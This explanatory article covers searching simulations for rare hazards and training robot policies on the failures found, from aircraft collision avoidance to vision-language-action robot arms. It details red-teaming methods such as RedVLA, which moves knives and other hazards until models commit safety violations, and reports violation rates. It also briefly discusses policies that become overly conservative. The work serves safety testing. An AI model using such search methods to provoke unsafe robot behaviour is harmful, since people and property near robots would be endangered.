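# Searching simulations for rare and adversarial hazards to train cautious robots

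## What it means to search for a robot's failures and train on them

A robot that learned its behaviour from data can work well for thousands of hours and then hurt someone in a situation missing from that data. Searching simulations for hazards can reveal such situations early. An algorithm varies the simulator's settings until the simulated robot does harm. Engineers then train the robot on the situations the algorithm found and repeat the search on the retrained robot. These methods come largely from testing aircraft systems and automated cars, and researchers now apply them to industrial robot arms and large pretrained robot models.

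### A table, a glass and a hand

For example, a robot arm might clear a table while a person sits at it. The arm's policy is the learned program that turns camera and joint-sensor readings into movements. Engineers rebuild the table in a simulator, a program that computes how the arm, the dishes and the person move and collide. They leave adjustable the numbers that set where the glass stands, where the person's hand rests, when the hand starts to move and how fast it moves. These numbers are the scenario parameters, and one complete setting of them is a scenario. A run is one simulation of the policy acting in a scenario from start to end.

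The engineers also write down a safety condition, here that the arm never touches the hand, and count any run that breaks it as a failure. Most layouts are harmless, so the search algorithm uses distance to decide where to look. It records how close the arm came to the hand in each run, then tries new layouts similar to those with the smallest gaps. A run in which the gripper passes two centimetres from the fingers is therefore useful even though it isn't a failure. Suppose that after several thousand runs the algorithm has found forty layouts in which the arm hits the hand. In most of them, the glass stands just behind the hand and the policy moves the arm straight toward the glass.

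The engineers then train the policy on these forty failures until it goes round the hand or waits for the hand to leave. They mix in ordinary layouts so that it can still clear a table. Then they run the search again, because the retrained policy may fail in different ways. For example, it may keep its gripper clear of the hand but swing its elbow through the same spot. The engineers add any new failures to the training set and repeat the cycle until a search of reasonable length finds none. This does not prove the policy is safe, since a better search might have found a failure.

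This case is invented, but its elements appear in existing tests. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a set of simulated test tasks for robot arms, includes tasks in which the arm works beside a simulated person and others in which a human hand is at the object the arm has to handle.

### How the policy learns

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial. The engineers write a reward function that assigns a number to each step, such as +1 when a dish reaches the tray and −10 when the arm touches the hand. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, G = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T, often with later rewards counted less. The learning algorithm simulates many runs and adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. As Lee (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, the algorithm must be able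 to run the simulator but doesn't need the equations for its physics. Lee also warns that optimizing a policy this way does not by itself guarantee that every action is safe.

A policy can also learn by imitation, copying the actions in recorded runs. Fine-tuning means training an already trained policy further, by either method, on a smaller and more targeted set of data. It is the usual way to change a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a large pretrained network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. To build a VLA model, developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it on robot demonstrations.

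Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, ran one round of search and training on three vision-language-action models. Their search varied 25 numbers, including the positions of the objects, the camera and the lamp, and the colour of the table. The model π0.5 completed 98% of the standard pick-and-place tasks but only 38% of the tasks in layouts found by the search. After the team fine-tuned it on its own successful runs in other layouts from the search, its success rate rose from 38% to 82% in the found layouts and fell to 96% on the standard tasks.

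Domain randomization, an older and simpler remedy, trains the policy on scenario parameters drawn at random from fixed ranges. It doesn't search for failures, so its results depend heavily on the ranges. When Zhao and colleagues drew parameters close to the standard layout, the stronger models produced few failures. Layouts drawn from the full permitted range were so hard for the weakest model, π0-FAST, that 3,200 runs gave no layout in which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, which left nothing to imitate.

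### Unfinished tasks and harmful ones

In that experiment, "failure" meant that the robot did not finish its task. But the arm in the opening case can leave the glass standing without harming anyone, or clear the table and bruise a hand. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction with two terms from formal logic. A liveness property requires that a good event eventually occurs, such as the table being cleared, while a safety property requires that a bad event never occurs, such as a blow to the hand. A single run is enough to prove that a safety property has been violated. From here on, a failure is a run that violates a stated safety property.

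In practice, a robot can complete its task and still behave unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) rechecked simulated runs of VLA models for excessive contact, disturbed bystander objects, unstable grips and contact of the robot with itself. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe. In a kitchen benchmark, 38–56% of the *successful* runs broke at least one safety rule. Many of these violations are surely milder than hitting a person, but a score that counts only finished tasks records none of them. Some common test tasks would reveal few collisions even if they were scored for safety. *VLSA* (2025) notes that objects in the original LIBERO tasks, a standard benchmark for robot arms, rarely collide with the arm. It introduced a safety-critical version that reports the share of collision-free runs separately from the share of completed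 tasks.

Training can have two aims, robustness and caution. A robust robot still succeeds at its task when conditions change. For example, it picks up the glass even if the lamp has moved or the table is blue. A cautious robot avoids harm, when necessary by slowing, keeping its distance, stopping or asking, but still does the task when that is safe. Zhao and colleagues trained for robustness. For each layout their search found, they kept the shortest successful run for the policy to copy, which is sensible when the only danger is missing a bowl. If a person's hand were on the table, the same rule would favour a run in which the robot didn't wait for the hand to move.

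The training objective has to include caution in some form, such as a constraint. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which trains a policy for the highest task return among policies whose safety costs stay within set limits, so finishing faster cannot make up for a collision. However, a policy can also stay within the limits by hardly moving, which makes it useless. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), this type of fine-tuning often leaves some violations in place or makes the robot overly conservative. Its own method, which pursues the task inside an estimated safe region and switches to recovery near the edge, cut accumulated safety cost by 57% on average and raised the task success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. Improving safety therefore doesn't always reduce task success, though it still can.

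Aviation has had the same problem for decades. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews the warning systems that tell pilots to climb or descend. It counts unnecessary alerts as a defect, along with missed ones, because pilots who get too many unnecessary alerts stop trusting the system.

### Why ordinary training data runs short

Suppose the arm hits a hand in 1 of 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing no hits in 10,000 runs is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%, and the chance of seeing exactly one is about the same. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one, the engineers need about 30,000 runs, and there is little to learn from a single failure. At half a minute per run, a real arm would have to work next to a real person for more than ten days without a pause.

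Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but rare harm is still hard to train against because it barely changes the average return. With a penalty of 10 for touching the hand, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 lowers the average return by 0.001. Suppose a more careful approach path would prevent every collision but lower the return by 0.01 per run because it is slower. An algorithm that maximizes average return will not learn that path unless the penalty exceeds 100. Training on failures found by search changes this calculation by making collisions common in training, but the higher collision rate can also make the arm so cautious that it pulls away from every hand.

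Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, make the general argument that dangerous events are hard to learn from because they are rare and occur in a space with a huge number of variables (weather, road layout, the behaviour of everyone nearby). Most of the data therefore carry almost no information about these events, and the little that exists is mixed in with so much normal driving that the network's learning signal becomes very noisy. The problem gets worse as a system becomes safer, because the system then has fewer dangerous moments to learn from. Liu and Feng don't think it depends on the shape of the distribution, although people in the car industry usually speak of a "long tail" of odd events. They report that in the perception part of driving, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the standard techniques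 for unbalanced data usually cope with ratios below a thousand to one.

Liu and Feng themselves raise an objection to this. People learn to drive in under a hundred hours without rehearsing every accident, so a model that reasons and generalizes well might not need the rare data. Pretrained VLA models are built partly in the hope that this is true. The fall from 98% to 38% when an algorithm chose the positions of objects, camera and lamp suggests that pretraining is not yet enough, at least for that model and for finishing tasks.

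### From aircraft to cars to robot arms

Engineers of aircraft collision avoidance systems were the first to face this problem in full. After mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, new rules required large aircraft in the United States to carry a system that warns the crew and recommends a manoeuvre. Scripted flight tests had to keep the aircraft safely apart at all times, so they could not show what happens when aircraft get too close. Katz and colleagues recount that, from the 1980s on, engineers used radar records to build encounter models, which are probability models of how aircraft move when they come near each other. A computer can draw any number of simulated encounters from such a model, but few of them are dangerous. If one encounter in a billion brings two aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, estimating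 that probability reliably takes billions of draws.

Adaptive stress testing replaced random sampling with a search. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, let a reinforcement learning algorithm control the disturbances in the simulator and rewarded it for reaching a near-collision through a likely sequence of them. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the warning system then in service, and reported their findings to its developers, who spent 15 months alternating between simulated evaluation and changes to the system's logic. This was the same loop as the table-clearing one, with engineers and an optimizer in place of the training algorithm.

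*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to cars. The algorithm controlled pedestrians at a crosswalk and the noise in the car's sensors. The driving program under test was deliberately simple and ignored anyone who had not yet stepped onto the road. The search found collisions that resulted from this limitation.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2020) then applied this kind of search to robot arms. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems*, they used an optimizer to generate risky human behaviour around an industrial robot. In *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) noted that such safety testing had so far been used mainly for automated vehicles and aerospace. Their example shows that even a modest workplace can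 have too many possible behaviours to test exhaustively. A worker who performs six steps, each chosen from four actions, can follow 4,096 different sequences. If the walking speed and the two coordinates of the workpiece can each take only five values, there are 512,000 behaviours to simulate.

In all this work, people used the search for testing and decided for themselves what to do about the results. Feeding the results straight into the training of a large robot model is more recent. Zhao and colleagues do this, and *VLAMotor* (2026) does it differently, by repairing failed runs into correct demonstrations and fine-tuning the model on those.

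### Any failure, the likeliest failure, and the failure rate

Corso and colleagues divide the search for failures into three tasks. Let p(x) be the estimated probability that scenario x occurs in real use; p is called the nominal distribution. *Falsification* looks for any x in which the system breaks its safety condition. *Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing x with the highest p(x). *Failure probability estimation* estimates how often a scenario drawn from p ends in failure.

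At the table, falsification might find a scenario in which a person thrusts a hand into the closing gripper a tenth of a second before contact. No policy could avoid that failure, so training on it teaches the robot nothing. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment. They argue that in many domains a failure is almost always reachable, so the interesting question is which failures are probable. Most-likely failure analysis would favour a more probable scenario, such as a person reaching for the same glass as the arm. But a likely failure can also be unavoidable, so filtering by probability only partly solves the problem. Other filters measure directly whether some policy could have done better. The best known is regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own.

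Training needs falsification most, but it needs the harder kind that finds many different failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) observes that falsification methods tend to settle on a single kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues measured how this affects training when the failures are unfinished tasks. They compared their search, which rewards variety, with one that only maximized the failure rate and produced layouts clustered around a few configurations. For two of the three models, training on the clustered layouts helped, though less than training on varied ones. For π0-FAST, average success over the standard tasks and three sets of hard layouts fell from 52% to 46% with the clustered layouts, but rose to 56% with the varied ones. After training on the clustered layouts, the model even did slightly worse on fresh layouts from the same narrow search.

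The likelihoods from most-likely failure analysis then help decide how much practice each failure should get. A failure that occurs when someone reaches for a glass should get more than one that occurs when someone juggles it, because reaching is more likely. The failure rate is needed to judge the result, though not to produce training material. A count of the failures found can't replace it, because that count depends on how thorough the search was as well as on how dangerous the arm is.

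## Describing hazards so that a computer can search them

Before a search starts, engineers have to decide what the simulator may change, what counts as a failure, and which scenarios are plausible enough to matter. These decisions limit what any algorithm can find. If the simulated person at the table never moves their hand, no search will reveal that the robot arm hits moving hands.

### From a sentence to a set of numbers

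*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defined the three levels of detail at which car engineers commonly describe test situations. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car following a truck through a motorway curve. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. It can also include probability distributions over the ranges and conditions that link several parameters. In the example, "following" becomes the condition that the truck is further along the lane than the car. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, and is the only kind a simulator can run. The table applies the three levels to the table-clearing robot, with invented numbers.

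| Level | Motorway | Table-clearing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A car follows a truck through a curve | A person reaches across the table while the arm picks up a glass |
| Logical | Ranges for lane width, curve radius and both vehicles' positions; the truck is ahead of the car | Glass 20–60 cm from the arm's base; hand 5–40 cm from the glass; hand speed 0.1–1.5 m/s; reach starts 0–4 s into the run; glass and hand do not overlap |
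| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Glass at 45 cm, hand 12 cm from it, 0.8 m/s, reach starts at 1.5 s |

The levels exist because people need plain language to list hazards, while the simulator needs numbers. Menzel and his co-authors developed them with some funding from Volkswagen and in discussion with members of the PEGASUS project. According to Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, the project, which ended in June 2019, aimed to develop a procedure for testing automated driving functions.

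*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) puts the definitions into mathematical form. If X is the set of permitted parameter settings, a logical scenario is a function L that turns each setting x in X into a concrete scenario L(x). The search looks for values of x that make the robot fail. Neurohr and colleagues also point out that the 2018 definition left unclear whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or the whole course of events. When testing a robot, a concrete scenario can fix only the starting conditions and the rules by which everything else moves, because nobody knows what the robot's policy will do until it runs.

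Engineers still have to choose how the person moves. They can script the hand's path, but then the hand won't react to the robot's arm and may hit it where a real person would have pulled back. Or they can let a behaviour model control the hand, but if the simulated person dodges better than a real one would, the search will miss real collisions.

Translating a hazard from words into parameters can leave part of it out. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, identifies a major source of gaps in specifications as the mismatch between the operating conditions described in words and those covered by the parameters. For example, "a glass" includes tumblers, wine glasses and wet glasses, but a logical scenario that varies only the position of one tumbler leaves out the others.

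The ranges can also be too wide. ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction*, part of the main standard for driving scenarios, OpenSCENARIO, warns that a logical scenario may contain physically impossible combinations. In its example, a car drives for 24 seconds, starting at 0–20 km/h and ending at 40–80 km/h, while its position along the road changes from 25–60 metres to 150–350 metres. A car that speeds up steadily from rest to 40 km/h covers about 133 metres in that time, but the ranges allow a setting that requires it to cover 325. Conditions linking the parameters would exclude such settings. The 2018 definition allowed for these conditions, but Neurohr and colleagues report that practitioners did not use them, so the early versions of the standard left them out.

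### What the simulator may change

Starting positions are the easiest parameters to search, since two or three numbers place an object. Most of the 25 numbers that Zhao and colleagues varied describe where an object, a camera or a lamp is. Shape is harder to vary because describing an object such as a mug takes many numbers, so searches over shape usually need a program that generates objects.

Friction and mass can each be described by one number, but they don't show up in a camera image. A policy may be unable to detect that a glass is slippery until the glass starts to slide, so the safe response is often to grip every glass as if it might slip. Sensor faults such as noise, blur or a blocked lens change what the policy observes but not the world itself.

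Describing motion over time takes the most numbers. If the simulator updates the position of a hand ten times a second in three dimensions, a five-second reach takes 150 numbers. Engineers can use far fewer by assuming a straight reach with a starting point, a target, a speed and a delay, but then the search can't find a person who hesitates halfway. Adaptive stress testing keeps the full sequence and chooses the disturbances one step at a time.

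### Measuring how close a run came to harm

To test a robot, we need to specify what it must avoid as well as the scenario. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes its definition of a test case from the standard ISO/PAS 21448, which defines it as a scenario together with criteria for passing and failing. The criterion is usually binary, such as whether the arm touched the hand.

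A binary criterion is enough to count failures but gives little help in finding them. If one layout in 10,000 leads to a collision, a search will probably run thousands of layouts that all return "no failure", with no way to tell which came closest to a collision. A graded measure ranks those layouts, so the search can move toward failures. The table-clearing search used the smallest gap between arm and hand, f(x) = minₜ dₜ(x), where dₜ(x) is the distance between them at time t in layout x. A failure is a run with f(x) = 0.

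Distance doesn't account for speed. Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a gripper 20 centimetres from a hand and approaching at half a metre per second has 0.4 seconds left. For a gripper at rest two centimetres from the hand, time to collision is undefined because the gap isn't closing. Traffic engineers also use post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a patch of road and another entering it. This measure detects near misses in which the two paths cross but the vehicles are never on a collision course.

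Other measures describe how severe a collision is. For cars, the usual measure is the sudden change in velocity, which engineers use to estimate the risk of injury. For robot arms, it is often contact force. Force can distinguish a light touch from a hard impact, but it is zero until contact, so a search that uses force alone has no more guidance than one with a binary criterion until it finds its first collision.

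The search will favour events that score well on its measure, even if they are harmless. A search that minimizes the distance between a robot arm and a simulated hand may produce many slow, harmless passes at one centimetre and few fast ones at ten. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in driving. Earlier methods chose another car's behaviour by how close it came to a collision or how harshly it forced the tested car to swerve, which often produced unrealistically aggressive driving.

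### RedVLA: putting a knife in the robot's way

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made all of these choices explicitly for VLA models in *RedVLA*. Their method takes an ordinary task from the LIBERO benchmark, adds one hazardous object to the scene, and moves that object until the robot does something unsafe. The instruction to the robot stays the same.

They define harm through yes-or-no tests on the simulation. Each test φ(s, a) equals 1 if a certain event, such as the gripper holding a knife, occurs when the robot takes action a in state s, and 0 otherwise. They combine the tests into three kinds of safety cost.

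| Safety cost | Equals 1 when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | φ(sₜ, aₜ) = 1 at a single moment t | The arm hits a wine bottle |
| Cumulative | Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ) > η, a fixed limit | The arm knocks a bowl again and again |
| Conditional | φ_pre holds at some t₁ and φ_cons at a later t₂ | The stove is on, then the robot puts a book on it |

The cumulative cost accounts for contacts that are minor individually, and the conditional cost covers actions whose danger depends on their order or place. For example, putting a fork in a microwave is dangerous only if the door then closes. The tests that measure force use a default threshold of 100 newtons. The hazards fall into four groups, none of which covers contact with a person: damage to objects, misuse of dangerous items, damage to the robot, and harm to the surroundings, such as fire.

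People place the hazard first. An annotator runs a stand-in VLA model on the ordinary task, and a program marks where the gripper travels, closes, or bobs up and down. The annotator puts a suitable object in one of these places and adjusts it by hand until the stand-in model commits the intended violation. Annotators made 135 scenarios this way, spending three to five minutes on each.

An algorithm then adapts each scenario to the model under test. It runs the model and finds the point x* where the gripper came closest to the object or, for hazards that involve grasping, the nearest point where the gripper closed. If there was no violation, it moves the object from its position pₖ toward that point:

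pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + α · (x* − pₖ) / ‖x* − pₖ‖

The step α is one centimetre. If the new position would put the object inside another one or make the scene collapse, the algorithm halves the step and tries again. It stops at the first violation or after ten rounds, so the object moves at most ten centimetres. All the safety costs are binary, so the guidance comes entirely from the distance between the object and the gripper's path.

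Zhang and colleagues tested six VLA models. Averaged over ten groups of scenarios, the intended violation occurred in 64.9% of episodes for OpenVLA, the weakest model, and in 95.5% for π0.5, the strongest. In 36% to 64% of all runs, depending on the model, the robot completed the task but also broke the safety condition. Violations were more common with the stronger models, probably because a hazard on the way to the target affects only a robot that gets that far. OpenVLA committed the conditional violations, which require several correct steps in a row, in only 23–28% of episodes.

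These rates describe how often the search succeeded within its limit of ten rounds. When the team reran finished scenarios on the model each had been adapted to, 46% to 71% of single trials ended in a violation. The hand-placed scenarios had already produced violations in 39% to 57% of trials before the algorithm moved anything. Much of the danger therefore came from the annotators' placement, and the search added to it.

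Another experiment compared types of parameters. In ordinary scenes, blurring, compressing or partly covering the camera images cut task success from 94% to 66% on average, and garbled or wrong instructions cut it to 44%, but the violation rate never exceeded 5.2%. With a hazardous object in the scene, the violation rate was around 90% whether or not the images were clean. The comparison is somewhat uneven because a scene without a knife offers fewer ways to cause a violation, but it still suggests that a search over sensor faults alone would mostly have found unfinished tasks rather than violations.

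The effect also appeared on real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. The team laid a knife on the target object and set cups along the arm's path. The robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials, on tasks they completed over 90% of the time without these hazards.

The team also used the found failures to build a guard, a small network that reads π0's internal signals at every step and halts the arm when its estimate of the risk gets too high. The guard does not change π0 itself. They collected 400 unsafe and 400 safe runs on ten tasks, held out all runs from two tasks, and trained the guard on 70% of the rest. Half of the safe runs contained a hazard that the robot had avoided, so the guard could not learn to stop whenever a knife was present. The guard cut violations from 90.9% to 31.4% on tasks it had trained on, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on the two held-out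 tasks. Ordinary task success fell by about 4% on the familiar tasks and 10% on the new ones.

### Is the task still possible?

It is easy to make a robot fail by giving it an impossible task. Zhang and colleagues therefore require the task to stay feasible. In their formal statement, the search maximizes the expected safety cost on the condition that the expected task reward stays above a threshold δ:

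maximize E[J_C] subject to E[J_R] ≥ δ

Both averages are taken over runs of the policy under test. Read literally, the condition requires this policy to still complete the task often enough. In one group of scenarios, the robot has to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it, but it puts a mug, a milk carton or a water bottle there instead. All six models had violation rates between 23% and 97% in this group, but their success rate was 0%, so by the formula these scenarios should not count.

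In practice, the team applied a looser condition. An annotator and a reviewer checked that a collision-free path existed in theory, so that an ideal, safety-aware robot could still do the task, but no actual policy or motion planner had to complete it. The failure of six models trained on the same benchmark does not prove that the task is impossible, because the models may well share a weakness. But a person's judgement that a path exists is also weak evidence, especially for a task with several steps.

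Some scenarios seem to meet only a third, weaker condition, that the robot could avoid harm by giving up. The list of hazards includes target objects moved progressively out of reach, so that the arm damages itself straining for them. No policy would let the robot fetch an object it can't reach, but the robot could avoid the damage if it stopped trying. In the worked example for a book on a stove, the annotators called the scenario feasible because the robot "could avoid the book or turn off the stove", although turning off the stove would prevent the fire but leave the coffee unmade.

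A robot can learn to work around a hazard from a scenario it can complete safely, and to stop from one it can only abandon. A cautious robot needs both lessons, but if engineers label both kinds of scenario "feasible" and reward only finished tasks, it learns nothing from the second kind. A search could distinguish the two by recording one safe run per scenario and whether that run finished the task.

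### Which scenarios are plausible

Checks of physical validity remove the most unrealistic layouts. In *RedVLA*, a program that generates starting layouts lets the objects settle under gravity and discards the layout if anything falls off the table. It also rejects final layouts in which objects overlap by more than five millimetres or press on each other with more than 50 newtons. A knife lying along the rim of a bowl passes all of these tests, but they don't measure how often anyone leaves a knife there.

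A nominal distribution is the estimated probability of each scenario in real use. For driving, engineers can estimate parts of it from recordings. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes the basic procedure, in which engineers record a test drive, identify the concrete scenarios in it, and assign each to a logical scenario. Counting the concrete scenarios then shows which parameter values are common. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) presents concrete scenarios extracted this way from highD, a set of motorway traffic recordings.

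Counting works for ordinary traffic but not for crashes, which are too rare. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presents NeuralNDE, a simulator designed to reproduce both accurately for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Roadside sensors tracked every vehicle there, and a neural network learned from these tracks to predict a probability distribution over the next movements of all vehicles, given their last two seconds of movement. The simulator draws movements from this distribution, advances the traffic by 0.4 seconds and repeats.

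On its own, this network crashes its cars far too often, because small errors matter most in tight situations, where the recordings have few examples. Yan and colleagues therefore added a second network that corrects movements just before a collision, and a rule that lets a fraction of the collisions happen. They set this fraction by trial. If fraction qᵢ gives a simulated crash rate of cᵢ and the real rate is c*, the next fraction is qᵢ₊₁ = qᵢ · c*/cᵢ. If the simulator produces three times the real crash rate, the next fraction is a third of the current one. A further adjustment matches the mix of crash types to police reports from 2016 to 2020.

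The finished simulator had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, against 1.21 at the real roundabout, but the team had tuned it until these rates matched. Better evidence of its realism comes from crash severity, the distances between vehicles in near misses and post-encroachment times. The tuning did not target these directly, yet their distributions all came close to the real ones.

A nominal distribution also depends on location. Yan and colleagues cite an average of about one crash per million miles for human drivers. The roundabout, which has one of the highest crash rates in Michigan, has roughly 200 times that rate. A car tested against average traffic would look much safer than it would be there.

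### Homes and factories

Few homes or factories could supply such data. A sensor at a roundabout records thousands of drivers who follow the same rules on the same road, but a camera in a kitchen records one household, if the household agrees, and the next kitchen has different furniture and glasses and perhaps a toddler. Police write reports on car crashes, but nobody reports a near miss in a kitchen, such as a sleeve catching a pan handle without pulling the pan off the stove. Factories record accidents, but their reports rarely contain the exact movements in the seconds before. Even good recordings would show how people behave without the robot. Yan and colleagues raise the same concern about cars, since drivers may act differently around an automated one.

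The search for failures needs only ranges and a measure of harm, but engineers also need a nominal distribution to estimate which failures are likely or how often the robot will fail. Suppose the arm hits the hand in 40% of runs in which the hand rests behind a glass. The arm hits someone at 4 meals in 10,000 if that arrangement occurs at one meal in 1,000, and at 200 in 10,000 if it occurs at one meal in 20. The simulator can measure the 40% precisely, but the fifty-fold difference comes entirely from a guess about how often people rest a hand behind a glass. Engineers who have to guess can at least report the failure rate for several guesses.

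A small amount of accident data can help make generated hazards plausible, even when it is too little to estimate probabilities. Stoler and colleagues started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of traffic accidents. They discarded unclear videos and unavoidable collisions, which left about 144, and reconstructed the paths of 385 road users. They then took a network trained on a large set of everyday driving and used these paths to refine its representation of unsafe behaviour. To create a hazard, the method generates 32 possible paths for another car, keeps the six that come closest to the tested car, and picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

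Driving policies trained on these hazards succeeded 9.2% more often, on average, than policies trained on hazards from the original methods. Their crash rates were nearly the same, though, at 28.6% compared with 28.5% for one method and 30.7% compared with 31.3% for the other. Most of the gain came from cars leaving the road less often, which suggests that the original methods' less realistic hazards had taught policies to swerve too hard. Videos of kitchen or workshop accidents could similarly guide a search for hazards that robot arms might face. They would show which hazards resemble real accidents, but the probability of each would still be a guess.

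## Algorithms that search for failures

A search algorithm proposes a scenario, runs the policy in it, receives a score and uses the scores so far to choose the next scenario. At the table, the score is the smallest gap between arm and hand, so a lower score means more danger. Most of these algorithms treat the robot and the simulator as a black box and need only the score, so they work as well on a hand-written controller as on a large neural network. The algorithms differ in how they use past scores, and therefore in which failures they miss.

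### Random and grid search

Grid search takes a list of values for each scenario parameter, runs every combination and maps where the policy fails. Ten values for each of four parameters make 10,000 runs, which is feasible, but doing the same for the 25 numbers that Zhao and colleagues varied would take 10²⁵ runs. A grid can also miss a failure that lies between two of its values.

Random search draws scenarios from fixed ranges or from the nominal distribution. The number of runs it needs depends on how rare failures are, not on the number of parameters. Because no run influences the next, it can't get stuck in one region, but it also can't use a near miss to guide later runs. Latin hypercube sampling, a common refinement, divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses each slice once, so even a small sample covers each range evenly.

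Random sampling produces many runs in which the robot is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, tried to reduce this waste with a second round of sampling. Kim tested a hand-written pick-and-place program on a simulated Franka arm, varying eight parameters that included the object's friction, mass and size, the number of obstacles and the error in the arm's joint positions. In a first round of 10,000 Latin hypercube runs, the arm succeeded 33.3% of the time. Kim then divided the range of each continuous parameter into ten bins and kept the part of the range where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. In another 10,000 runs within these narrower ranges, the arm succeeded 63.9% of the time.

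From both rounds, Kim estimated the friction μ* at which the arm has an even chance of handling an object of mass m kilograms:

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

The formula gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. Kim writes 0.62 for the second, which does not follow from the formula. Engineers could use the curve as an operating limit, for example by keeping heavy, slippery parts away from the arm. Kim has not yet checked the curve on a real robot.

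The benefit of the second round is less clear. Kim also trained a model to predict failure from the parameters and measured its AUC, the chance that it rates a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. The AUC rose from 0.754 with the first round alone to 0.780 with both. But Kim reports the same 0.754 for 20,000 evenly spread runs and doesn't explain why twice the data made no difference. The second round also covered only 31.1% of the zone between 30% and 70% success, whereas sampling evenly within the narrowed ranges should have covered about 40%. The binning may explain this, because a bin's success rate is an average over all the other parameters. For example, a friction bin with 50% success may consist of light objects that the arm always lifts and heavy ones that it always drops.

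The boundary between success and failure also differs from the boundary between safe and harmful runs. Across both rounds, 20.4% of the arm's unsuccessful runs ended in a collision, while 38.1% ran out of time. Timeouts were the most common type of failure at low friction. Above a friction of 0.77, where the arm succeeded more often, collisions were the most common, at 42.8% of unsuccessful runs. Engineers searching for harmful runs should therefore compute the bins from the collision rate.

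This approach also needs a policy that sometimes succeeds. Kim ran seven VLA models in a separate set of 68 scenarios, and none completed any of them, even with ordinary objects and lighting. One of the models, a fine-tuned version of Nvidia's GR00T N1.6, had completed 97.65% of its tasks in the LIBERO simulator. Kim attributes the failures to differences between the simulators and points out that the hand-written program completed all 68 scenarios. That is a weak check, though, because such a program probably doesn't depend on the camera images or action conversion that the VLA models need.

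### Bayesian optimization

When each run takes a lot of time or computation, it makes sense to choose the next scenario more carefully. Bayesian optimization fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the scores of untested scenarios. The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which gives both a predicted score m(x) and an uncertainty s(x) for every scenario x. One common rule is to run the scenario with the lowest m(x) − κ·s(x), where κ sets the weight given to uncertainty, and then refit the surrogate to the result.

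For example, suppose the surrogate predicts a gap between arm and hand of 8 ± 1 cm in one layout and 12 ± 5 cm in another. With κ = 2, the two values are 6 and 2, so the algorithm runs the second layout. Its predicted gap is larger, but the prediction is so uncertain that the true gap could easily be smaller. When the search ends, engineers have the most dangerous scenario found and an estimate of the danger in the other scenarios.

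Corso and colleagues call Bayesian optimization a natural choice when each run takes a lot of computation or when the same scenario gives a different score each time. Its main weakness is that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many parameters and many runs. The surrogate model also usually assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. This assumption can fail when a robot touches objects, since moving a glass by a millimetre may make the robot drop it instead of gripping it firmly. Corso and colleagues describe a version that keeps one surrogate for the whole space and separate ones for small regions. When a region stops yielding lower scores, the search restarts in another.

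### The cross-entropy method and a search that stalls

The cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over scenarios and shifts it toward dangerous ones. As Moss (2021) describes it in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, the algorithm draws a batch of scenarios from the distribution, runs them, keeps the most dangerous few (the "elites"), refits the distribution to these and repeats. If the distribution is normal, refitting means computing the elites' mean and spread. Engineers can then draw as many dangerous scenarios as they need for training from the resulting distribution. A version that also weights the elites by their likelihood can estimate failure rates.

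The method can stall even in a simple problem. Suppose the sideways offset of a glass from where the policy expects it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 cm, and the grasp fails if the glass is more than 4 cm too far to the right. The search ranks runs by how far right the glass is, since that determines how close the grasp came to failing, and refits the distribution to the top 10%.

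| Round | Mean offset | Standard deviation | Chance that a draw exceeds 4 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 cm | 1 cm | 1 in 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.75 cm | 0.41 cm | about 1 in 40 million |
| 3 | 2.48 cm | 0.17 cm | practically zero |
| 4 | 2.77 cm | 0.07 cm | practically zero |

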